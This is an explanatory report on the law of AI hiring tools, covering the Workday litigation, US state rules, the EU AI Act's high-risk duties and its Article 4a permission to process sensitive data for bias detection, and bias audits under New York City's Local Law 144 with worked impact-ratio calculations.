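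Workday's new arguments, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), rely heavily on missing data. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, because each employer chooses whether to switch them on. It adds that the claimants' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyse age, because the data the claimants obtained contain no ages. Workday also says that members of the collective describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

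This last comparison is weaker than it sounds because people joined the case after employers had turned them down, so they would mostly report rejections whether or not the tools discriminate. A proper comparison needs the selection rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers. After almost four years of litigation, a court has accepted that a vendor can be liable, but the claimants apparently still lack the age data they would need to prove that this vendor is liable.

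### State rules on hiring tools

California's Civil Rights Council has written the agent theory into its employment regulations. Since 1 October 2025, the regulations have treated a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, including when it uses an automated system. Employers must keep data from such systems for four years. Under the regulations, anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is also relevant to a discrimination claim and to any defence, as are the quality of the tests, their results and the employer's response.

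Under that rule, a defendant with privileged tests will usually have to disclose them to get credit for testing. If it keeps them secret, it may look as if it did no testing. An employer can avoid this choice by commissioning one audit that it is willing to publish and getting separate legal advice on the findings, but it then has to accept that claimants will read the audit.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars employers from using AI in recruitment or hiring if the effect is discriminatory, even if they did not intend it, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected class. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for these decisions. Group data is scarce, but an older Illinois law on video interviews requires some employers to collect it. An employer that relies solely on AI analysis of a video to choose whom to interview in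 person must collect applicants' race and ethnicity and report each year who advanced and who did not. An employer can avoid this duty by having a person take part in the choice.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, SB 24-205, which would have required vendors and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It focuses on telling people about the automated system, explaining adverse decisions and offering human review. The attorney general enforces it, so applicants will still have to bring discrimination claims under other laws. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills.

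### Why the AI Act treats hiring tools as high-risk

American state laws mostly regulate the results of using a hiring tool, while the EU AI Act treats the software more like a regulated product, with checks before sale and monitoring afterwards. Apart from its outright bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Point 4 of Annex III puts recruitment and selection systems in that group, including those used to target job advertisements, filter applications and evaluate candidates.

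Whether the Act classifies a tool as high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that this purpose is determined by the provider's sales materials as well as its instructions, so a vendor cannot advertise a tool for ranking applicants and then disclaim that use in the small print. The Act also covers American vendors if they sell the system in the EU or if a client uses its output there.

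A simple filter may fall outside the Act. Its definition of an "AI system" requires the system to infer how to produce its output, which excludes a rule written entirely by people, such as one that rejects everyone without a driving licence. Discrimination law still covers that filter, as it would a neural network.

Article 6(3) also lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and does not materially influence decisions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect deviations from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment. The provider must document its reasoning before it sells the system.

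This exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. Profiling, a term the Act takes from the GDPR, means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work. A score for how well an applicant suits a job is almost certainly profiling, even if a recruiter reads every CV afterwards. A program that converts CVs into one layout or finds times for interviews could still qualify for the exemption, but a converter that loses foreign qualifications may put applicants from ethnic minorities at a disadvantage.

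Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI that infers emotions from biometric data in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines apply this ban to recruitment, so vendors may not sell employers in the EU a video interview tool that rates enthusiasm from facial expressions.

### Duties before and after sale

The provider, usually the vendor, is whoever develops the tool or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, usually the employer or a recruitment agency, is whoever uses the tool under its own authority.

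| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Examines training, validation and testing data for bias and takes measures against it (Article 10(2)(f) and (g)) | Ensures that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative (Article 26(4)) |
| Risk and oversight | Manages foreseeable risks and designs the tool for human oversight (Articles 9 and 14) | Assigns competent people with the authority to oversee it (Article 26(2)) |
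| Records | Keeps technical documentation for ten years (Articles 11 and 18) | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months (Article 26(6)) |
| Information | Gives deployers instructions, including known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups (Article 13) | Tells applicants that it uses the tool and explains decisions on request (Articles 26(11) and 86) |
| After sale | Monitors the tool and corrects problems (Articles 20 and 72) | Monitors its use and informs the provider (Article 26(5)) |

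Article 10 concerns data sets, so a vendor may correct for managers' lower ratings of women in its training data without knowing what impact ratio a client's score threshold will produce. The duty to manage risks is broader because it covers foreseeable harm to fundamental rights once the tool is in use. But the Act sets no maximum disparity and requires no particular fairness measure, so two vendors could test the same model differently and both believe they had complied.

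Providers of hiring tools carry out their own conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, and no outside auditor has to check it. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can examine the documentation later. Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

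Post-market monitoring is the provider's duty to keep checking a high-risk system after it is in use. The provider must actively collect and analyse data about the tool's performance, and some of that data will have to come from clients. Client data can show how the distribution of scores has changed, or how often recruiters override a recommendation. A drop in the average score after an update may reveal a technical fault, but it does not show whether women's scores fell more than men's. The Act does not oblige employers to record applicants' protected attributes for this purpose. Article 4a permits some processing of sensitive data to detect bias, but it expressly creates no duty for employers to look for bias.

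Providers must use this monitoring to report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination appears to qualify. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but an impact ratio of 0.74 is a breach only if the employer cannot justify it. The provider would have to judge whether the employer can justify the ratio, which depends on the jobs being filled, and the employer has little incentive to admit that it can't.

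### The new start date and the unfinished guidance

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools.

Many tools will remain exempt from the EU AI Act's high-risk duties even after those duties take effect. A high-risk system already on the market by the start date comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A vendor that updates its model every few months will probably make such a change soon, but an employer that keeps an old version unchanged might not come under the duties for years, although discrimination law already applies to that version.

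The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on the high-risk categories, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that date. The guidelines should help with borderline products such as CV parsers, but they cannot bind the courts.

Technical standards matter more to vendors, because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on managing bias, prEN 18283. It creates no presumption until they finish it and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Even then, the presumption would apply to the AI Act and not to discrimination law.

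### One rejected applicant under both laws

Suppose that in 2028 an employer in the EU buys a newly released screening tool that gives low scores to people with career gaps. The tool passes 34% of women and 46% of men, as in the earlier example, but nobody has recorded the applicants' sex. Elena, who spent four years caring for her children, applies and is rejected.

The employer should have told her that it was using the tool. She can ask under Article 86 for a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. A useful answer would tell her that the career gap lowered her score, so she would know which rule to challenge and could rely on national statistics, as Schuch-Ghannadan did. The answer would not include selection rates, because Article 86 concerns the decision about her and does not require a comparison of groups.

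If the court presumes discrimination from these facts, the employer has to justify the rule. The employer may produce the vendor's conformity assessment, but compliance with the AI Act is not a defence. The Act leaves discrimination law in place, and under its preamble, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful. The Act also expressly lets member states keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

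The vendor's file can still help the employer show that the rule is suitable, and perhaps that it is necessary. If the vendor tested a version without the career-gap feature and found that it predicted job performance much worse, the employer has some evidence of necessity. If that version predicted equally well, the file is strong evidence for Elena.

The EU AI Act requires a vendor's technical documentation to cover tests for potentially discriminatory impacts, so the vendor cannot lawfully avoid creating this evidence. An applicant may not see it, because the vendor prepares the documentation for the authorities and the Act gives applicants no right to read it. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority, and a national court may be able to order disclosure under its own procedural rules.

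Workday's successful privilege claim would be hard to repeat for such a file. Beeler relied on the facts that the tests served legal advice and that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator, whereas a provider tests under the AI Act to satisfy a regulator. Privilege rules differ across European countries, but the distinction between legal advice and regulatory compliance is likely to matter there too. American claimants may also ask a vendor that sells in both markets for its European documentation.

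If the vendor or the employer has no records, Elena could present that as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. Germany's Federal Labour Court generally treats a public employer's failure to meet its duty to invite a severely disabled applicant to interview as grounds for presuming disability discrimination. A court might reason similarly about an employer that ignored its monitoring duties under the AI Act, although a missing log is less closely linked to sex discrimination.

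She would still normally claim compensation from the employer. She could complain about the vendor to the market surveillance authority, which can fine it or order corrections, but the AI Act does not entitle her to damages.

An employer that retrains the tool on its own past hires can become its provider. Under Article 25, whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and affects the system's compliance, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. Moving a score threshold within the range that the instructions allow should not count, and neither should retraining that the vendor planned and assessed in advance. Retraining the model on ten years of managers' ratings on the employer's own initiative probably would.

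The employer would then need its own conformity assessment, technical documentation, bias examination and post-market monitoring. The original vendor would no longer be the provider of that version, but under the amended Article 25 it must hand over the necessary documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing. Elena's discrimination claim would change little in law, since the employer was already answerable to her, but in practice the employer could no longer say that only the vendor knew how the model worked.

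A company that puts its own name on a high-risk tool also becomes a provider, as when a recruitment agency offers clients a vendor's product under its own brand. A contract may leave the provider's duties with the vendor. An employer that asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs probably becomes a provider too, perhaps without realising it, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. In this case, a contract cannot leave the provider's duties with the chatbot's developer. If the developer has clearly specified that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, it does not have to supply documentation or technical access. The employer would then have to examine training data it has never seen.

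## The EU AI Act's permission to use sensitive data against bias

From December 2027, vendors of hiring tools will have to examine their data for bias. To check for ethnic bias, they need information that Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids them to record. Article 4a of the AI Act lifts that ban for detecting and correcting bias, under strict conditions. Regulation 2026/1744 added Article 4a in July 2026, replacing a narrower permission in Article 10(5).

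### Who may use the data

Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk systems. An employer using a hiring tool could not rely on it, nor could the developer of a system outside the high-risk list. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) gives the example of a Dutch dating app. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told the app's developer to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination, but dating apps are not high-risk, so the developer had no permission to use the ethnicity data it needed.

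Paragraph 1 of Article 4a keeps the old permission for providers of high-risk systems. Paragraph 2 extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. An employer with a CV ranker and the vendor of a CV converter that falls outside the high-risk rules can now both use it. The permission does not cover tests of a filter written entirely by people, because such a filter is not an AI system.

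Recital 9 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that deployers' actions can cause bias too. An employer might do so by setting a high score threshold. The recital calls bias detection a substantial public interest, which links Article 4a to one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR and removes the need for applicants' consent. It also says the permission should apply early enough for vendors to use it to prepare before their high-risk duties begin.

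Paragraph 2 expressly creates no duty to test. This matters because an organisation still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible basis for providers, since the AI Act requires them to examine their datasets. An employer has no such obligation, and a vendor's will not apply until December 2027. Until then, both would probably have to rely on legitimate interests, which gives people a right to object. If too many people object, van Bekkum warns, the remaining data may no longer be representative.

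### The six conditions in one vendor's test

Suppose a vendor is about to release a tool that ranks CVs. The vendor lawfully holds 50,000 CVs with no record of ethnicity, and wants to know whether the tool shortlists applicants from an ethnic minority less often than others. An employer has agreed to try the tool on its own applicants, and both companies want an outside auditor to compare the groups' shortlisting rates.

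Under condition (a), the vendor must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively. Invented pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name would show whether names affect the ranking, but not whether the ranker gives lower scores to career histories that are more common in the minority. Synthetic records generated from real ones can preserve such patterns, but van Bekkum points out that the developer first needs a real sample that includes ethnicity, and may need the permission to obtain it. The vendor could also use anonymous figures from a national statistics office, but these describe the general population, which may differ greatly from the people who apply for these jobs.

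Both paragraphs of Article 4a also require the processing to be strictly necessary. Van Bekkum concludes from the Court of Justice's case law that the vendor must define its purpose precisely and choose the least intrusive method that works. It should not record the ethnicity of all 50,000 people if a sample is enough. The vendor needs about 860 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 30% and 24% (an impact ratio of 0.8) at the usual 5% significance level. But if one applicant in ten belongs to the minority, it has to ask about 8,600 people to find 860 minority applicants, even if everyone answers.

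Condition (b) requires technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The vendor could store the ethnicity answers in a separate system that its marketing and product software cannot read. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, objects in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that advanced AI tools can easily re-identify pseudonymised data. The objection is strong for CVs, because a list of employers and dates often identifies someone without a name. The vendor can reduce this risk by keeping only a code, a score and an ethnicity in its test file.

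Condition (c) requires access to the data to be strictly controlled and documented, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see it. This is hardest for a small vendor whose few engineers build, test and support the product. Ruohonen adds that software engineers often lack the security knowledge needed to meet these requirements.

Condition (d), which bars other parties from receiving or otherwise accessing the data, causes the most trouble in hiring. The European Commission's 2021 draft required only "appropriate" safeguards, and the European Parliament added a ban on passing data to third parties in May 2023, according to van Bekkum's slides, published by CNIL (2023). The condition suits a company that develops, uses and audits its own tool. But in hiring, the vendor has the model, the employer has the applicants and the auditor has to compare them. If the employer asks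 applicants for their ethnicity, it may not send the answers to the vendor or show them to the auditor. Ruohonen concludes that a developer would breach the condition by sharing sensitive data with outside bias specialists, although the GDPR has rules that allow such sharing.

Article 4a also does not let the auditor collect the answers, because the auditor is neither a provider nor a deployer. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes a similar gap in the first draft, which gave data brokers no permission to collect sensitive data on a provider's behalf.

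The auditor might argue that it is a processor, the GDPR's term for an organisation that handles data only on another's instructions. The GDPR does not count processors as third parties, but Article 4a refers to "other parties" without defining the term. The same uncertainty affects a cloud company that stores the vendor's files. Courts may well decide that processors are not "other parties", because few vendors could use the permission without a cloud host. However, an auditor that only follows the vendor's instructions is not very independent.

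It is safer for the employer to keep the ethnicity answers and for the vendor to send it the tool's scores. The employer can then match the scores to applicants' answers, run a program written by the auditor, and report how many people in each group applied and how many the tool passed. The auditor can check the program and the arithmetic, but has to trust the employer's records. Very small groups need extra care. If three people from a minority applied and none passed, the totals reveal each person's result to anyone who knows who they were. A cryptographic protocol by He and colleagues is designed to calculate such totals without even the employer seeing the answers.

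| | Vendor | Employer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it has | The model and its scores | The applicants and their results | The method for comparing groups |
| Permission to use ethnicity data | Paragraph 1 | Paragraph 2 | None of its own |
| What it can pass on | Scores linked to codes | Totals for each group | The test program and the findings |

The vendor may also depend on another company's language model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines recruitment systems that use such models to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. When testing such a system, the vendor should send the model only the CVs, then match the scores to people's ethnicity on its own computers.

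Under condition (e), the vendor must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. If it corrects the bias by removing one feature and then updates the model three months later, it cannot test the new version on the same people. Ruohonen considers this a problem because companies often keep retraining their models after launch. The vendor must keep its technical documentation for ten years, but an authority that reviews it in 2032 will not be able to recalculate the totals, because the data behind them will have been deleted.

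Condition (f) requires the vendor to record why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough. The vendor should write down these reasons and the alternatives it tried before it contacts anyone. The record also includes what bias the vendor suspected, and a data protection authority can ask to see the record.

None of these conditions applies to a test for sex or age bias, because neither attribute is special category data. The ordinary GDPR rules still apply, but they contain no ban like the one in condition (d), so the employer has much more freedom to involve an auditor. If the auditor wants to compare minority women with other applicants, all six conditions apply, because the comparison uses ethnicity data.

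### Collecting new data

Article 4a lets organisations "process" sensitive data, and the GDPR's definition of processing includes collection. Van Bekkum reads the same word in the old Article 10(5) as permission to collect. The text gives little support to a narrower reading under which vendors could test only data they already held, and that reading would leave most of them with nothing to test. Collection must still be strictly necessary, so a vendor that already has a suitable sample should not send out another questionnaire.

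The permission does not oblige anyone to answer, so an applicant can still leave a question about disability blank. The European Disability Forum (EDF) complains in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* that the public interest in correcting bias can now outweigh a person's right to refuse. The complaint is stronger when an employer reuses a health record it already holds, or a vendor infers ethnicity from surnames, because the person may have no opportunity to refuse.

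### The national bans

EU law now permits a Danish employer that uses a CV-ranking tool to process applicants' ethnicity, although Danish law bans the employer from requesting it. An EU regulation prevails over national law where the two conflict, but neither Article 4a nor recital 9 specifies whether the permission conflicts with such a ban.

The employer could argue that the EU extended the permission to deployers because it considered their audits important, and that the extension would have little effect in Denmark if the ban still applied. The employer could also argue that Article 4a falls under the Danish Act's exception for cases where special legislation provides otherwise.

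On the other hand, Article 4a says only that organisations "may" process the data, so an employer can comply with both laws by not asking. The permission applies alongside the GDPR, which lets member states make more specific rules for employment. The amended Article 2(7), reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, says the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected except through two articles, including Article 4a. Article 2(7) therefore confirms that Article 4a changes data protection law, but it does not mention labour law.

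Denmark could also cite Article 2(11). In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, this provision preserves national rules that give workers more protection when employers use AI. But it is doubtful whether a general ban from 1996 counts as a rule about AI, or whether job applicants count as workers.

National bans seem more likely to remain enforceable against employers than against vendors. EU law permits employers to use sensitive data but does not require them to, whereas it will require vendors to examine their data, which a national ban could obstruct. The Danish ban is in any case addressed to employers. Until a court decides, an employer in Denmark, Finland or France that asks about ethnicity relying on Article 4a alone risks breaking national law.

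### Tools in live use

He and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the exception covered only training, validation and testing data, even with the Commission's proposed extension.

For vendors of high-risk tools, the final text supports this reading. Paragraph 1 permits only the work described in Article 10(2)(f) and (g), which concerns those three kinds of dataset, and the Act defines testing data as data for evaluating a system before its release. Van Bekkum believes legislators left out monitoring deliberately, to stop providers from processing sensitive data throughout a system's life. *It's complicated* (2025) explains that Article 15(4) does address some bias after release, in systems that keep learning in use and whose biased outputs may feed back into their inputs. But paragraph 1 does not refer to Article 15(4), so a vendor that must prevent such feedback has no clear permission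 to measure it with ethnicity data.

Paragraph 2, by contrast, does not mention Article 10 or any dataset. It permits the detection of biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. According to recital 9, the extension is meant to reach biases that result from deployers' actions, and these arise when an employer uses the tool. Most employers have no training data to examine, so the paragraph would be almost useless to the employers it names if it covered only development data. The reading by He and colleagues therefore does not fit the final wording for deployers.

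A court could still disagree. According to Recital 9, the wider permission has the same "limitations" as Article 10(5), and the restriction to datasets could be one of them. The deletion rule also fits a single investigation better than permanent monitoring. An employer that examines six months of results, corrects the problem and deletes applicants' answers has a much better case than one that collects such answers from every applicant indefinitely.

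On this reading, the vendor has to monitor its tool after sale but has no clear permission to use ethnicity data to do so. The employer has that permission but no duty to test the tool, and it is not allowed to give the vendor its applicants' answers. A firm that develops a ranker for its own hiring is both provider and deployer, so it avoids most of this problem.

### The argument over an exception

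Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius asked in a 2023 article whether the GDPR needed a new exception for using sensitive data to counter bias. In van Bekkum's summary, the GDPR effectively banned this use wherever people could not give valid consent, and the two knew of no national law in Europe that solved the problem for AI developers. They recall in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025) that the Dutch government told parliament in 2020 that it intended to allow such use in certain cases. The United Kingdom already had its monitoring exception.

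Van Bekkum's slides also list arguments against an exception: data breaches, unforeseen uses and a chilling effect on the people whose data an organisation collects. According to the slides, no safeguard is perfect. Synthetic data, for example, become less accurate as they protect privacy better.

Ruohonen thought the law as it stood in 2024 was more permissive, and that the original AI Act had largely met the need for an exception. But he relied on Article 10(5) for ethnicity data, so he did not show that the GDPR alone was enough. The employer using the tool also could not rely on that article.

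The Commission proposed the wider permission in November 2025. Its stated aim was to make it easier for companies to comply with data protection law, according to IPEX, a document exchange for EU parliaments. The proposal would also have lowered the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (which oversees the EU's own institutions) recommended keeping the "strictly necessary" test and clearly limiting the permission's scope, the National Law Review reports. Legislators restored "strictly necessary" but still opened the permission to every provider and deployer.

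EDRi and its partners, including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, fear that the change will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. They also point to weak oversight of systems that are not high-risk, which are exempt from most of the AI Act's requirements. EDF argues that companies will decide for themselves whether they need the data and whether they have stayed within the limits. This is a fair description, since none of the six conditions requires advance approval. Data protection authorities can investigate and impose fines, but only if they learn of the testing.

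According to EDF, networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions have also warned against normalising large-scale collection, although equality bodies need evidence of discrimination in their own work. More than 80 children's organisations and experts asked legislators to exclude children's data. Article 4a contains no such exclusion, so it covers a 16-year-old who applies for an apprenticeship.

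To find out whether a video interview tool gives low scores to people with atypical speech, a vendor needs to know which applicants have it. To correct the bias, the vendor may need many recordings of their voices, which is far more than an auditor needs from them just to compare selection rates. EDF objects that disabled people would supply this valuable material without meaningful choice or fair payment, while the vendor profited from the better product.

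EDF would prefer stronger duties on developers and users of AI, but meeting a stronger duty to find ethnic or disability bias would often require the same data. Who may hold the data is the more practical problem. Condition (d) is meant to protect applicants, but it leaves their answers with the vendor or the employer, both of which have an interest in the result. An independent body that applicants might trust more cannot use Article 4a and generally has to ask for their explicit consent.

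### The proposed changes to the GDPR

On the same day in November 2025, the Commission published a separate proposal to amend the GDPR, often called the Data Omnibus. Article 4a does not depend on this proposal, which was still pending when EDRi criticised it in June 2026.

EDRi says the Data Omnibus would create further exceptions for sensitive data in AI development, including where a developer finds it impossible or disproportionately difficult to remove such data from a dataset. That could help a vendor whose training CVs mention churches, trade unions or illnesses. It would be of little help in an audit, because scattered mentions in CVs do not show which group each applicant belongs to.

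EDRi also worries that the proposal could narrow what counts as personal data in practice. If coded records were no longer personal data for an auditor who could not identify anyone, the employer would have a better argument for sharing them despite condition (d). Applicants would then depend even more on the auditor being unable to identify them.

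## Audits based on attributes that applicants declare

Auditors can calculate selection rates by asking applicants for their sex, ethnicity or age and comparing the answers with the tool's results. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring audits of this kind. Employers must publish the audit results, so outsiders can see how well the method works when many applicants don't answer.

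### What Local Law 144 covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool to screen candidates, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice.

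The law applies to tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, it does so only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If a CV score counts for 40% of a decision and an interview for 60%, the employer needs no audit.

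The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, says in its guidance *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that software for searching a bank of CVs or inviting people to apply is also exempt, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

The auditor compares two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories, and the fourteen combinations of the two, which makes 23 impact ratios. The law doesn't require comparisons by age, disability or religion. It takes its categories from the federal EEO-1 report, so if the EEOC abolishes that report, the city will probably have to write its own list.

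Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it, although an applicant could still sue the employer for discrimination.

### Measuring scores against the median

For a tool that passes or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates. Many tools only score applicants, and the employer sets the cut-off. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it, which the city calls the scoring rate. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

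An auditor who uses the median does not need to know each client's cut-off, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 510 men and 490 women score above the median. The women's ratio is 0.96, which is the figure the published audit would show. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of those are men, the selection rates are 7% for men and 3% for women, and the ratio is 0.43.

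The city's rules include a worked example of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The ratio for women is 0.82, which looks acceptable. For Asian women it is 0.33, because 3 of 12 scored above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, the best-scoring group. Combining sex with race and ethnicity can therefore reveal a disparity that the comparison by sex hides. But one more Asian woman above the median would have raised the ratio to 0.44, and when an auditor compares fourteen small groups with the best-scoring one, some ratios will be low by chance.

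The rules let the auditor leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must explain the omission and still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. In another of the city's examples, with more than 2,500 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women. There are 17 of them, so the auditor could omit it. That is reasonable for 17 people, but the rule depends only on a group's share of the data. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 1,900, which is large enough to measure.

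### Pooled, invented and inferred data

The audit should normally use historical data, meaning data from real use of the tool. An employer may rely on data pooled from several employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The employers need not have been hiring for the same kind of job.

Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide one employer's results. Suppose an employer had 100 male and 100 female applicants, and the tool passed 60 of the men and 30 of the women, for a ratio of 0.5. If the auditor adds 4,900 men and 4,900 women from other employers, where half of each group passed, the pooled ratio is 0.99. The employer can publish that figure as its own audit result.

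If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the employer may use test data, which means any data other than historical data. DCWP has not set a standard for statistical significance or requirements for producing test data. Its guidance also lets employers use test data if they do not collect demographic data from applicants, so an employer can comply without asking applicants their sex or race.

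DCWP's guidance bars employers from filling in missing demographic data with estimates, such as an ethnicity that software infers from an applicant's name. The adopted rules contain no such ban. They define historical data as data "collected" during the tool's use, and DCWP evidently reads this as excluding inferences. A court might disagree, since the rules do not specify how an employer must learn an applicant's category. Under DCWP's reading, an auditor may not estimate real applicants' ethnicity but may still test the tool on invented applicants.

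### Few audits and weak enforcement

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers in the law's first year. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may use no automated tool, and others may have decided that their tool carries too little weight in the decision for the law to cover it. An outsider cannot tell which explanation applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The published results are probably better than those of the tools in general use, because an employer with a poor first result can give the score less weight and then no longer has to publish anything.

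The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and found its enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached DCWP. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

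DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools. Fines can reach $1,500 for a repeat violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Stricter enforcement could lead more employers to publish audits, but applicants could still decline to answer demographic questions.

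### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The team, which included staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours searching company websites because the city keeps no central register. Some companies had replaced older audits with new ones at the same web address. The team found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and, where the report named it, one type of job.

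Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make the source clear. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither data set can show how the tool treats real people. Reports from different employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, also contained identical results, which suggests that these employers shared pooled data or a single audit.

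In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. An audit with 23 ratios has many chances to produce a low one, especially in small groups, so the 53% figure does not mean that half the tools discriminate. It is also consistent with an earlier finding by Wright and colleagues that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8.

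Some auditors did not follow the prescribed formula, which divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate and so cannot produce a ratio above 1. Such ratios appeared in 54% of the audits. Most of these came from a single firm, whose way of combining data sometimes led it to compare groups with one that did not have the highest rate.

The law requires employers to publish the date they began using the tool, but the researchers could not find it in 86% of the audits. In 83%, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Missing answers affect the ratios because the rules require the auditor to leave these people out of the calculation and report only how many there were.

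### How far the unknown applicants could move a ratio

Gerchick and colleagues used those numbers to work out how wrong a published ratio could be. Suppose an audit has x applicants whose group is unknown. Any number of them might belong to the group in question, and the tool might have passed any number of those. The group's selection rate is lowest if all x belong to it and the tool rejected every one, since each extra rejected member pulls the rate down. It is highest if all x belong to the group and the tool passed every one. The true rate therefore lies between these limits:

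lowest rate = selected ÷ (applied + x)

highest rate = (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

Here "selected" and "applied" count only people known to belong to the group. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most successful group gives the limits of the impact ratio.

For example, a tool passes 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, the most successful group has a pass rate of 0.5, and the group of another 40 applicants is unknown. The published ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.5, or 0.90. If all 40 belonged to the first group and failed, its rate would be the lowest possible, 45 ÷ 140, or 0.32, for a ratio of 0.64. If all 40 belonged to it and passed, its rate would be the highest possible, 85 ÷ 140, or 0.61, for a ratio of 1.21. It would then be the most successful group, and the auditor would have to divide by its rate instead.

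This assumes that all 40 people belong to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is unlikely. They also tried assuming the unknown applicants split between groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If the group makes up a quarter of the known applicants, 10 of the 40 would belong to it, and the range shrinks to between 0.82 and 1.00. This assumption covers only which group the applicants belong to, so the calculation still allows for the tool having passed all 10 or none.

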